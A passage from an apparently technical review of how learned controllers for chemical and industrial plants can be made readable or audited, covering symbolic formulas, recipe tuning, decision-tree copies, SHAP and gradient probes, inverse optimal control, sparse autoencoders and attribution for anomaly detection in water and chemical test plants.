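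The constant at the end is less expected. When the reactor is exactly at S, the formula requests a temperature 6.47 K lower. Setting T, T₃₀ and the new setpoint equal and solving for T shows that the reactor would settle about 3.2 K too cold if the PID loop had time to reach each setpoint. The offset probably compensates for the loop's tendency to run hot during batches of 10 to 40 minutes, but it could become an error in a longer batch or after someone retunes the loop. With a neural network, someone would have to think of the right experiment to discover this.

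Compared with the PID loop at a constant setpoint, the formula reduced temperature deviation on the simulated reactor by 0.3%, 33.5%, 37.7% and 30.1% at setpoints of 352, 358, 362 and 365 K. The first reduction was small because the code never outputs a setpoint below 352 K, so the formula had no room to cool the reactor further. The formula improved on the existing controller, but Hein and Labisch did not test a neural policy on the same task, so we can't tell how much performance, if any, was lost by using a readable formula.

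### Learning the numbers in a fixed recipe

Batch plants usually follow a recipe, such as starting the feed pump at a certain rate, waiting until the tank reaches a certain level, and then stopping the pump. Experts choose the steps and the numbers. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the steps and trained a neural network to choose the numbers. Their recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 parameters, including the slope of the feed ramp, the temperature setpoint, two PID tuning constants (gains) and the conditions for ending a phase. The network sets each phase's parameters based on the reactor's state when the phase begins.

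Over 50 simulated batches, the learned recipes finished more than an hour sooner on average than a hand-tuned recipe and broke no limits. Nonlinear predictive control with an exact model of the reactor was faster still. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 reinforcement learning agents without a recipe, and only 58 of them finished all 50 batches within the five hours allowed. The best agent broke a limit in 1.54% of states and was slower than the hand-tuned recipe. So in this case the readable structure improved the policy, apparently because the network had much less to learn. The evidence that the learned recipes are safe is limited, because 50 batches without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of nearly 6% of batches (at 95% confidence).

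An operator can read the chosen numbers before a phase starts and compare them with the range that experts have approved. The predictive controller in the same study issued new commands every 30 seconds, too often for anyone to review them this way. But the operator can't tell from the numbers why the network chose a higher temperature today than yesterday. The fixed steps also rule out some good solutions. Talis, Pfafferott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recipe‐Free Synthesis of Optimal Operation Trajectories for Batch Processes* that a recipe's structure constrains the solution space, and they optimise batches without one.

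### Networks built around known control laws

Reinforcement learning can also use a PID controller. In the simplest version, the policy is the PID controller and training only chooses its gains, so the trained policy is just three numbers per loop.

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, went further and let a network change the gains at every time step, within fixed bounds, while a PID layer calculates the commands from those gains. They tested this on a simulated reactor in which A turns into the desired product B, and B turns into an unwanted product C. One loop adjusts the coolant temperature to control the concentration of B, and the other adjusts the feed to control the volume. On setpoints that included one outside the training range, the combined controller scored −1.33 (closer to zero is better), compared with −1.77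 for a PID controller with fixed gains and −2.08 for a neural network without the PID layer. The team calls the advantage over fixed gains marginal and says it may come from over-tuning of the PID controller.

A harder test included coolant temperatures above about 390 K, where the second reaction consumes so much B that further heating lowers its concentration. A controller that keeps heating to get more B then reduces it further, so its gain has to shrink or even change sign. The trained network and the fixed controller both kept a large positive gain and became unstable, scoring −4.04 and −6.81. Retraining the network with this region included raised its score to −2.07. An engineer who plotted the gains could have spotted the fault, because the gain stayed large and positive where the effect of heating reverses. Checking that the gains stayed within bounds would not have revealed it, since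 the permitted range for that loop, −5 to 25, includes both signs.

*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, a 2026 paper, extends the idea to batch plants by adding a method that corrects each batch using the errors of earlier ones.

The May 2026 study by Braniff and Tian starts from a different control law. They first solve a linear predictive control problem offline. The solution divides the possible states into regions and gives a linear formula for the command in each. They then set the network's weights to reproduce this law exactly, and add layers that have no effect until training changes them. Training involves no random exploration. On a reactor and an extraction column, the trained policies' performance came close to that of nonlinear predictive control. The reactor policy needed 25 training episodes, while the standard algorithms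 had 100 and did worse.

The method gives an auditor a known starting point. The auditor should be able to run the trained network and the original law side by side and list the states where they now differ, which is a much smaller job than explaining the network from scratch. But Braniff and Tian claim interpretability only for the starting point, and the original law's stability guarantee applies to the linear model. They leave stability after training to future work. Their third test, on four connected water tanks, was less favourable. The policy's objective value was 1,075 (lower is better), against 588 for nonlinear predictive control and 1,025 for the best standard algorithm, although the policy held the final levels much more accurately than the standard algorithm.

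### A tree that imitates a network

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as "is the temperature above 80°C?", that lead to an action at each end point, or leaf. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the usual approach is to train a network and then fit a tree to its decisions. The best-known method is VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

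1. Run the network in a simulator and record every state with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight equal to the long-run reward that the worst possible action there would lose, and draw a training sample in proportion to the weights.
3. Fit a tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree in the simulator, record the states it reaches, label them with the actions the network would have taken, add them to the data and return to step 2.
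5. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 is needed because the tree makes small mistakes that lead to states the network never reaches, and a tree trained only on the network's own runs has no examples of how to recover from them. The weights in step 2 make the tree use more of its questions on states where a mistake does a lot of harm. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

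A tree with three nodes was enough for cart-pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes and earned about 96% of the network's reward. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a 2021 paper on a rival method, notes that trees copied from networks perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) used trees with only 3 to 31 questions, which a building engineer could read in a few minutes. The trees were trained on two months of data and tested on 14 further days. Given enough questions, trees that added branches only where they helped came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

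A tree can move a valve abruptly, because each leaf normally holds one fixed action and the output jumps whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree kept the pole upright in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between force levels where the original network had varied the force smoothly. The success rate doesn't measure this switching, which would wear out a valve early. Putting a small linear formula in each leaf, as Bastani and colleagues did for one of their cart-pole controllers, allows smoother control but makes the tree somewhat harder to read.

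### How a copy can agree 99% of the time and still mislead

The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of test states in which it chooses the same action as the original. Suppose a network controls the cooling valve of a reactor, and an engineer fits a tree with a single question:

- Is the temperature 80°C or higher?
  - No: open the valve to 30%.
  - Yes: open the valve to 60%.

The engineer compares the two on 10,000 logged states:

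| State of the reactor | Logged states | Network's valve position | Tree's valve position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80°C | 7,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 80°C or higher, rising by less than 2°C a minute | 2,900 | 60% | 60% |
| 80°C or higher, rising by 2°C a minute or more | 100 | 100% | 60% |

The tree agrees with the network in 9,900 of the 10,000 states, so its fidelity is 99%. But it is wrong every time the reactor starts to run away. If the tree replaces the network, the plant loses its emergency cooling, and if the engineer only uses it to understand the network, they will wrongly believe that the valve never opens beyond 60%. A tree that showed emergency cooling the network did not provide would be worse, because it would make a dangerous controller look safe.

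Adding a question about the rate of rise would fix this tree. An algorithm that minimises disagreements is unlikely to add it, because it would improve agreement by only one percentage point, and someone who prunes the tree to make it more readable may well remove it. VIPER helps by giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more future reward. If a wrong action loses 1,000 in the runaway states and 1 elsewhere, those 100 states make up about 91% of the weighted sample, so they strongly affect which tree the algorithm produces. But the weights come from the network's estimates of future reward, which may be poor in rare states, and weighting can't help if the simulator never produced a runaway.

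Bastani and colleagues prove that a copy's fidelity, the share of steps at which it agrees with the expert, can be a very poor guide to its reward. They construct a task in which one copy disagrees with the expert at a single step and earns nothing, while another agrees at only one step and earns almost the full reward. When the task has 300 steps, the first copy's fidelity is 99.7% and the second's is 0.3%.

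In practice, a less faithful copy can outperform both a more faithful one and the original. *ReShap* (2026), a study of readable copies of game-playing agents, fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs for each action) to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and the regression in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the agent's reward and the regression earned 198%.

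A controller that performs perfectly in tests may still have a fault. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree never lost in testing, but a formal check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so copying had introduced the fault. The tree was small enough for the team to find the bad decision and correct it by adding one rule at the top.

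An auditor should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for normal running, operation near each alarm limit, and faults. In the invented example, they would be 100% for the first two rows and 0% for the third. The auditor should also watch the copy run the simulated plant by itself, because fidelity on recorded states doesn't cover the states that the copy's mistakes lead to.

### What readability costs in performance

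There is strong evidence that readable policies lose little performance on problems with few measurements. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 simpler policies to trained networks. On classic control tasks such as cart-pole, the simpler policies almost always matched the networks' performance. The chemical studies also support this, since the fixed recipe and the PID layer both improved on networks trained without them. Some of that advantage may reflect how badly the plain networks were trained, as only 58 of 288 agents could finish their batches.

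Rules are harder to keep both accurate and readable when many variables interact. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, the copies on average fell well short of the original networks on simulated robots and video games. Part of the reason may be how large a tree would have to be. If the right action depended on whether each of 10 measurements was high or low, in every combination, the tree would need 1,024 leaves. With 30 measurements, it would need about a billion. Real policies are seldom that irregular, but the robot that took 9,757 nodes shows how quickly a tree can grow. Formulas also get longer. In Braniff and Tian's extraction column, ten concentrations determine two flow rates, so the linear law needs up to 22 numbers in each region.

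Most of the evidence comes from robots and games, so it applies only indirectly to large plants. A plant is easier in one respect, because the learned policy may only have to choose a few setpoints for PID loops. That suggests using a readable policy for a single reactor or heating loop, and requiring a developer who proposes a neural network there to show what it would improve. For an optimiser that coordinates a whole site, a readable policy may be too crude, or too long for anyone to read. The designers may then have to accept a neural network and rely more on output limits, fallback controllers and trips.

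### Has anyone measured readability?

Kohler and colleagues observe that many papers call a policy interpretable without testing whether it is, and that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. Some papers count nodes instead. The heat pump study, for example, explicitly assumes that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret.

Node counts don't distinguish between working out what a controller will do in a given state and understanding its whole policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes its trees as providing "an interpretable audit trail", but a tree with a depth of 15 has about 1,800 questions. Following one decision is easy because it takes at most 15 of them. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a question would take about five hours, and the reader would still have to remember how the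 branches fit together.

Kohler and colleagues propose measuring the effort of the two tasks without human participants. They rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then use the code's running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Their results broadly agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. It is doubtful that this finding applies to process engineers, who use equations every day.

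*ReShap* reports a study in which 50 participants saw a decision tree and several states from the game Ms. Pac-Man, then tried to work out the tree's action. The study recorded their accuracy, their speed and how much they trusted the tree. This tests whether people can follow a path through a tree, but not whether they would notice a bad rule. The inputs also had no plain meaning, unlike plant measurements, which at least have names and units. One tree first checks whether feature 13, which an image-processing network computes, exceeds 0.81.

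None of the four chemical process studies tested whether people could understand the controller's rules. Hein and Labisch came closest, because they consulted experts when choosing the formula, and they write that experts can fully understand the code. But their explanation of the formula mentions only its three temperatures and leaves out the 6.47 K offset. They could have asked a few engineers from outside the project what the formula outputs when the reactor is already at its target.

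## Probing and explaining a neural controller

Sometimes a readable policy is too crude, and the designers install a neural network instead. An auditor can still study the network by changing its inputs and recording its commands. Saulières sorts explanation methods by what they explain: the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. SHAP, the method used most in industrial studies, explains single actions. Accidents usually develop over many actions, as the overfilling at Texas City did over three hours, so explanations of single actions are hard to use as evidence of safety.

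### A controller for compressed air

Factories use compressed air to drive tools and valves, and producing more pressure than they need wastes electricity. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller for a tool factory with three 30 kW compressors. Two run at variable speed, and the third is either on or off. The tanks and pipes hold about 5 m³ of air. The team recorded pressure, flow and power every five seconds for about two weeks, fitted a simulator to the records, and used it to train the controller by reinforcement learning.

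The policy takes the tank pressure, a forecast of air demand and each compressor's current output level, and outputs setpoints for the compressors. The team trained several versions, from one compressor with a single forecast value to three compressors with five forecast values spaced five seconds apart. A version with three compressors and three forecast values has seven inputs.

On a replay of one recorded day, the policy kept the average pressure lower than the factory's existing controller had, stayed under the upper limit of 8 bar, and used about 4% less energy. Bezold and colleagues did not run it on the real compressors. Because the existing controller's program is proprietary, they apparently compared the policy's simulated energy use with the existing controller's measured use. A simulation error of 6%, about what the Darmstadt simulator showed for electrical energy, would be larger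 than the saving.

### Sweeping one input

The simplest way to probe a controller is to vary one input over a range, hold the others fixed, and plot the controller's command. Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 bar in turn, each time raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor.

The controller's output rose smoothly with forecast demand when there was one compressor, but in jumps when there were three, much as an ordinary schedule starts another machine when demand crosses a threshold. An engineer can read a plot of this relationship without knowing anything about neural networks, and would notice at once if the output fell as demand rose.

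The plot covers only the pressures chosen for the sweep. Four of the five are at or above the 8 bar limit and the fifth is just below it, so the sweep tests how the policy behaves near the limit, but not whether it would recover from 6 bar. Sweeps also cover very little of the input space. Seven inputs with ten values each give ten million combinations, and five sweeps of ten values test 50 of them.

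### Averaging gradients

A gradient measures how much the command changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Software can calculate it exactly from the network's weights. For input j in state s, Bezold and colleagues calculated the size of the gradient,

g_j(s) = | ∂π(s) / ∂s_j |

where π is the policy, and averaged it over N = 800 randomly generated states:

G_j = (1/N) · Σ g_j(s_i)

Pressure had the highest average in every version. The first forecast value came second, and later forecast values and compressor levels had little influence.

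The absolute value in the formula discards the gradient's sign, so a policy that raised its output when the pressure was already too high would score the same as one that lowered it by the same amount. Averaging also hides rare behaviour. If one policy has a gradient of 0.2 everywhere, and another has a gradient of 20 in 1% of states and zero in the rest, both score 0.2. The second policy's steep gradient might reflect an emergency response or a dangerous instability.

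The ranking also depends on how the engineers scaled the inputs. In this study the scaled pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecast up to about 1. If both had the same constant gradient, the forecast would move the command about two thirds more over its full range than the pressure would. The gradient of the setpoint also doesn't show whether a change will switch on the on/off compressor, which starts when its setpoint passes roughly 50%. A change from 49% to 51% starts this 30 kW machine, while a change from 20% to 40% does nothing.

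### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the policy's actual command and its average command over a set of reference states. The score of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

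where n is the number of inputs, S runs through every subset of the other inputs, |S| is the size of the subset, and f(S) is the expected command when only the inputs in S are known. The formula is easier to understand as an average. Reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected command changes when input j is revealed, and average that change over every possible order.

Suppose a policy has two inputs, pressure and forecast. The expected compressor output is 0.4 of the maximum when neither is known, 0.7 when only the pressure is known, 0.5 when only the forecast is known, and 0.9 when both are known.

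| Order of revealing | Change due to pressure | Change due to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, then forecast | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Forecast, then pressure | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The two scores add up to 0.5, the whole difference between 0.4 and 0.9. Shapley proved that no other rule has this property while also giving equal scores to inputs with equal effects, zero to inputs with no effect, and consistent scores when games are added together.

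The proof leaves open what it means for an input to be unknown. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compare two common answers. One fills in the missing inputs from other states without regard to the known ones, which can create combinations that never occur. The other fills them in with values likely given the known inputs, which can credit an input the policy never uses.

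For example, suppose a tank has two pressure transmitters that always give the same reading, and the policy uses only one. Filling in values independently gives the unused transmitter a score of zero. Filling in likely values gives each transmitter half the credit, because either reading is enough to predict the command. An auditor who wants to know which transmitter would cause a wrong command if it failed needs the independent method. Although that method creates states in which the readings differ, a fault would produce the same kind of states.

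Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 random states as the reference and calculated scores for another 120. They also examined nine chosen cases, combining minimum, normal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. Low pressure and a high forecast raised the output, while high pressure lowered it. These cases include the low pressures that the sweep left out, but there are very few of them.

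Bezold and colleagues added each input's scores across all the compressor commands, which can hide an input's influence. If a high level on compressor 1 lowers that machine's setpoint by 0.3 and raises compressor 2's by 0.3, the total is zero. They suggest that compressor levels scored low because the policy prioritizes pressure and demand, or because the choice of compressor matters little in this system. Cancellation could also explain the low scores, and scoring each command separately would show whether it does.

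### What a disagreement between methods can reveal

SHAP and gradients both ranked pressure as most important and the first forecast value second, except in the version with three compressors and three forecast values. There, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients still ranked the forecast value higher.

Both rankings can be correct, since they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around a state, while a Shapley value describes the difference from a set of reference states. If the policy reacts to a compressor's level only when it crosses a threshold, SHAP can register the effect even though most gradients are near zero.

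The same version provided another comparison. After only five training iterations, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above everything else, including pressure. Bezold and colleagues take this as a sign that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. It can also be read more favourably to SHAP. A barely trained network may well respond to the wrong input, and a method that still put pressure first would be useless for finding bad policies. (Tests on models whose true causes are known can settle such questions better.)

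Compressor 1 stands out in both the barely trained policy and the fully trained one. This may be a coincidence, or the pattern may be left over from the random starting weights. Retraining from several different starting weights would help to tell these apart, because a leftover pattern should move to another input or disappear.

### Reading the reward

The reward is worth reading before any of these probes, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well. Bezold and colleagues give the formula:

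R = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)

pressure penalty = α · max(0, p / p_ref − 1)

Here p is the tank pressure, p_ref is the reference pressure and α is a weight. The penalty is 0.05α when the pressure is 5% above the reference. Below the reference, the expression in brackets is negative, so the penalty is zero, even at 50% below, when tools and air-driven valves might stop working.

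None of the three costs can be negative, so the best possible reward is zero. A policy could get that reward by leaving every compressor off and letting the pressure fall. The trained policy raises its output at low pressure, so something outside the printed formula must have influenced its training. The simulator may end a run when the pressure reaches a minimum, or the code may contain a penalty that the formula leaves out. The accompanying text mentions discouraging deviations from the reference, which would normally include low pressure. An auditor should ask for the code, because the real plant may lack whatever kept the pressure up in the simulator.

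The switching penalty applies only when a compressor exceeds the manufacturer's hourly allowance for starts, so starts within the allowance incur no penalty even though each one adds wear. The discount factor is 0.995 per five-second step, so a penalty ten minutes ahead counts for 55% of its value and one an hour ahead for less than 3%. Bezold and colleagues varied the penalty weights and found that moderate changes did not alter the general strategy. This makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on finely tuned weights, but it doesn't test whether a term is missing.

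The simulator's equations need the same scrutiny. Bezold and colleagues update the pressure with

next pressure = p + ΔV · p / V

where V is the storage volume and ΔV is the net volume of air added. For an ideal gas at constant temperature, this is correct if ΔV is measured at tank pressure. Manufacturers usually quote a compressor's flow at inlet conditions, which are close to 1 bar. With those figures in the formula, the simulated pressure would change about eight times too fast, and the policy would learn to control a different plant. Checking which flow the code uses would take a few minutes.

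### From plausible to safe

Bezold and colleagues describe the policy as "physically plausible, operationally safe, and efficiency-oriented". Their probes are good evidence that the commands usually move in the right direction, but safety also requires the pressure to stay within its limits over time and in every state the plant can reach.

The controller is hard to interpret partly because its network includes an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so the same inputs can lead to different commands depending on what came before. Most of the probes used single, static states. Testing a PID controller this way, with its integral term reset each time, would show its response to the present error but miss the effect of accumulated error. Bezold and colleagues call the policy "Markovian", meaning its command depends only on the present state, but their list of settings has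 the LSTM switched on. An auditor would need to know what the memory contained during each probe, because if it was blank, the results describe a controller that has just been started.

A generator that picks each input separately at random can produce a state in which all the compressors are at full output, demand is zero and the pressure is low. The plant may never stay in such a state for more than a moment, yet that state counts as much in the average as one that occurs every day. States from the plant's records would give more relevant averages but would leave out most emergencies. It would be better to report the results for the two sets separately.

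Explanations of single actions also leave out feedback, in which each command changes the pressure and the new pressure changes the next command. Suppose a controller and plant together multiply the pressure error by 1 − G at each step, where G combines the strength of the controller with the response of the plant. If G is 1.95, the error is multiplied by −0.95. The pressure overshoots each time, but after 50 steps less than 8% of the original error is left. An explanation that overestimates every command by only about 5% would make G appear to be 2.05. It would imply that the error is multiplied by −1.05 at each step and grows more than elevenfold in 50 steps, so it would wrongly describe a stable plant as unstable.

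Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, found this kind of gap in an experiment with an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright. They fitted simple if-then rules to the controller's commands near a given state. The rules predicted nearby commands well, but when the rules ran the pendulum, its motion differed considerably from its motion under the original controller. The team brought the two motions closer by adding examples from the whole range of states, and closer still by adjusting the rules to make the motions match. That adjustment needs a model of the plant, so any errors in the model carry over to the rules.

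Bezold and colleagues did calculate SHAP scores over time, but demand or pressure followed a preset pattern, so the compressors could not affect the pressure and the feedback was still missing. Pressure had positive scores throughout the pressure sweep, although high pressure should push the output down. That would make sense if the sweep stayed below the average pressure of the reference states, which an auditor should check.

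Even a complete explanation of an action may reveal little about its result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that turns right at a junction because a sign points right, although the left-hand route is equally long. The sign fully explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. Their team's earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), argues that Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions but not its performance. In the factory, an input might determine which of two identical compressors runs but have no effect on the pressure.

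Commands based on predictions are also hard to explain from current inputs. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, describe a greenhouse with a 25°C limit, where a predictive controller starts cooling at 22°C because it calculates that the sun will otherwise raise the temperature to 28°C. SHAP scores for the current readings would not show that the limit is the reason for cooling. Naagarajan and colleagues test such a reason by removing the action and calculating whether the temperature would then exceed the limit. Their full method needs the controller's explicit optimisation problem, which a network trained by trial and error doesn't have. But an auditor with a simulator can still cancel one of the network's commands and see what happens.

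Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the policy over multiple days and conditions, and they leave forecast errors, maintenance, wear and equipment failures to future work. They remain unsure what role the compressor levels play. They also write that robustness in rare and adversarial situations needs more research before safety-critical use. These limits are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the approach is suitable for real-world deployment. The evidence would support a supervised trial in normal control, with separate high- and low-pressure protection and the old controller as a fallback.

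### Inferring what the controller is optimising

Control engineers have another way to explain a controller, which takes account of feedback. Inverse optimal control starts from the controller's behaviour and looks for an objective that would make this behaviour optimal. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, propose it as an explanation method for black-box controllers. They approximate the plant near one operating point by a linear model, x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), where x is the deviation from the target and u is the control action. They then search for the weights Q and R for which minimising

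Σ [ xᵀQx + uᵀRu ]

would best reproduce the recorded behaviour. Q is the price of being off target and R is the price of control effort. Only their ratio matters, since doubling both leaves the best action unchanged.

In the simplest case, each action adds directly to the deviation, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the controller removes a fixed fraction K of the deviation at each step. For a controller that runs indefinitely, the ratio works out as

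Q / R = K² / (1 − K)

A controller that removes half the deviation at each step has a ratio of 0.5. One that removes a tenth has a ratio of 1/90, so it acts as if control effort were penalized very heavily. An engineer who had asked for tight control would see from this ratio that something had gone wrong.

Porcari and colleagues tested the method on predictive controllers, for which they knew the true weights. On a system with two state variables, the stated weights were 0.3 and 0.1 on the state variables and 1 on control effort. When the controller predicted ten steps ahead, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112 for the state variables. With five steps it recovered 0.014 and 0.041, so the controller behaved as if deviations hardly mattered and the second variable mattered more than the first. These recovered weights reproduced its behaviour better than the stated ones. The short horizon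 had in effect given the controller different weights from those its designers set, which input scores would not have shown.

The recovered objective describes the controller's behaviour but doesn't show that the controller was designed to optimise it. In the simple example, any K between 0 and 1 gives a valid ratio, even if K was chosen arbitrarily. A controller with K between 1 and 2 overshoots but still brings the deviation to zero, and no positive weights of this form explain it. The result also depends on the operating point. When Porcari and colleagues allowed only separate weights for a pendulum's angle and speed, they recovered 63.9 and 49.0 with the pendulum upright, but 29.1 and 19.6 with it horizontal.

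None of their tests used a neural controller or included limits on the state or the control action. Naagarajan and colleagues warn that inverse optimal control typically fails to reveal when a safety limit is the reason for a decision. The compressed-air policy would be a difficult case, because a squared-deviation penalty is the same above and below the target, while the reward as printed penalises only high pressure. An auditor could fit the weights separately to recoveries from high and from low pressure. A much smaller weight for low pressure would suggest that the missing penalty had affected the policy.

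### Looking inside the network

All of these methods treat the network as a closed box. Researchers who study language models also examine the activity of the neurons inside, but there is very little published work of this kind on controllers for industrial plants.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses tools from control engineering to interpret a neural network. For a given input, the method calculates how strongly a small change in the input affects each neuron, and how strongly each neuron affects the output. Directions of internal activity that score high on both measures matter most at that operating point. In one example, the input affects the most sensitive neuron ten times as much as the least sensitive one. That network has only four hidden neurons, with weights Moon chose by hand, so the example illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence about a working controller.

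More work exists on forecasting models, which plants could use to predict demand or equipment condition. This work relies mainly on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a sudden jump in the data. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six points inside Chronos, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters, then removed individual features and measured the effect on forecasts for electricity-transformer data. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as confirmation that the features are causally relevant.

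That conclusion is too strong for some of the data. In the largest run, removing any one of 200 features raised the forecast error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03), and removing more of them together barely changed the error further. Most of the rise therefore probably came from replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which happened in every test. A middle layer provides better evidence, because the error there rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as Mishra removed up to 64 features. Many of the features Mishra could label in that layer respond to sudden upward shifts, but across all six points, 82.8% of the features have no label.

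Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, avoid the problem of the imperfect copy by comparing the forecast after each removal with the forecast from the complete copy. Their autoencoder reproduced a forecasting model's behaviour more accurately than four others, but it was not consistently better on measures of what the features mean. They conclude that the meaning of a feature must be checked separately, even when the copy is accurate. In one test, about 231 features were active at once for one segment of one signal, far too many for an engineer to read. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), warns that many features extracted this way may be "non-causal or illusory".

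Robotics is closer to plant control. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A plant controller is usually much smaller and its inputs have names and units, so it should be easier to study. The compressed-air policy has two layers of 128 neurons each, plus a memory component. An auditor could switch off each of the 256 neurons in turn in the simulator and record the change in pressure in bar.

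## Checking whether explanations are correct and whether they help people

In the compressed-air study, SHAP and gradients ranked the inputs of one controller differently, and nobody could say which ranking was better because the correct one was unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing a fault themselves and checking whether the explanation identifies it. Some researchers test audits of language models in a similar way, by first training a flaw into the model. Even a correct explanation is of little use if the people who read it make the same decisions as before, and finding out whether they do requires experiments with workers and engineers.

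### Faults with a known cause

Many plants have anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when readings depart from what a model predicts. The alarm covers the whole plant, so operators still have to find the device that failed or that an attacker tampered with. Attribution can help by ranking sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to the alarm. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested how often the ranking leads to the right device.

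Two of their three data sets come from working test plants in Singapore, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. The plants' operators had attacked them, for example by falsifying a sensor's reading, and had recorded which devices they manipulated and when. The attacks contain 67 separate manipulations. The team added 89 more in a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They moved one sensor or actuator at a time two to five standard deviations from its normal average and let the rest of the simulated plant respond.

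They tried five detectors. Two of them, AR and PASAD, are statistical models that treat each signal separately. The other three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that predict the next value of every signal from the last 50 time steps. A network raises an alarm when its average squared error over all signals exceeds a level it almost never reaches in normal operation.

The simplest attribution ranks the signals by their own prediction errors. The team compared this baseline with eight methods from other fields. The best of these were SHAP; the saliency map, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the error; and LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour near the case being explained. To score a method, they divided the manipulated signal's position in the ranking by the number of signals, then averaged the result over all detected manipulations. A score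 of 0.2 means that the manipulated signal was, on average, at the edge of the top fifth. A random order would score about 0.5.

This is how the baseline did at the moment of the alarm:

| Detector | Manipulations detected (of 156) | Right signal ranked first | Right signal in top five | Right signal in top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
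| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the CNN, the right signal came first in only 39% of the detected cases. The CNN also missed 53 manipulations, so an operator relying on it would have seen the right device at the top of the list in 40 of 156 cases, or 26%. An average rank of 0.14 to 0.19 means roughly seventh to tenth place in a plant with 51 signals, such as SWaT.

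The more sophisticated methods did worse than this baseline. With the CNN, SHAP had an average rank of 0.224, LEMNA 0.246 and the saliency map 0.257. The order from best to worst was similar for the other two networks.

The same methods had performed much better in a cleaner test. The team changed one signal in a stretch of normal data by two standard deviations and treated the network's original prediction as correct, so the change was the only source of error. With the CNN on SWaT, SHAP ranked the changed signal between second and third on average, while the baseline ranked it around sixteenth. A supplier who demonstrates an explanation method on isolated changes like these is showing how it performs under the most favorable conditions.

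### Late alarms and on/off valves

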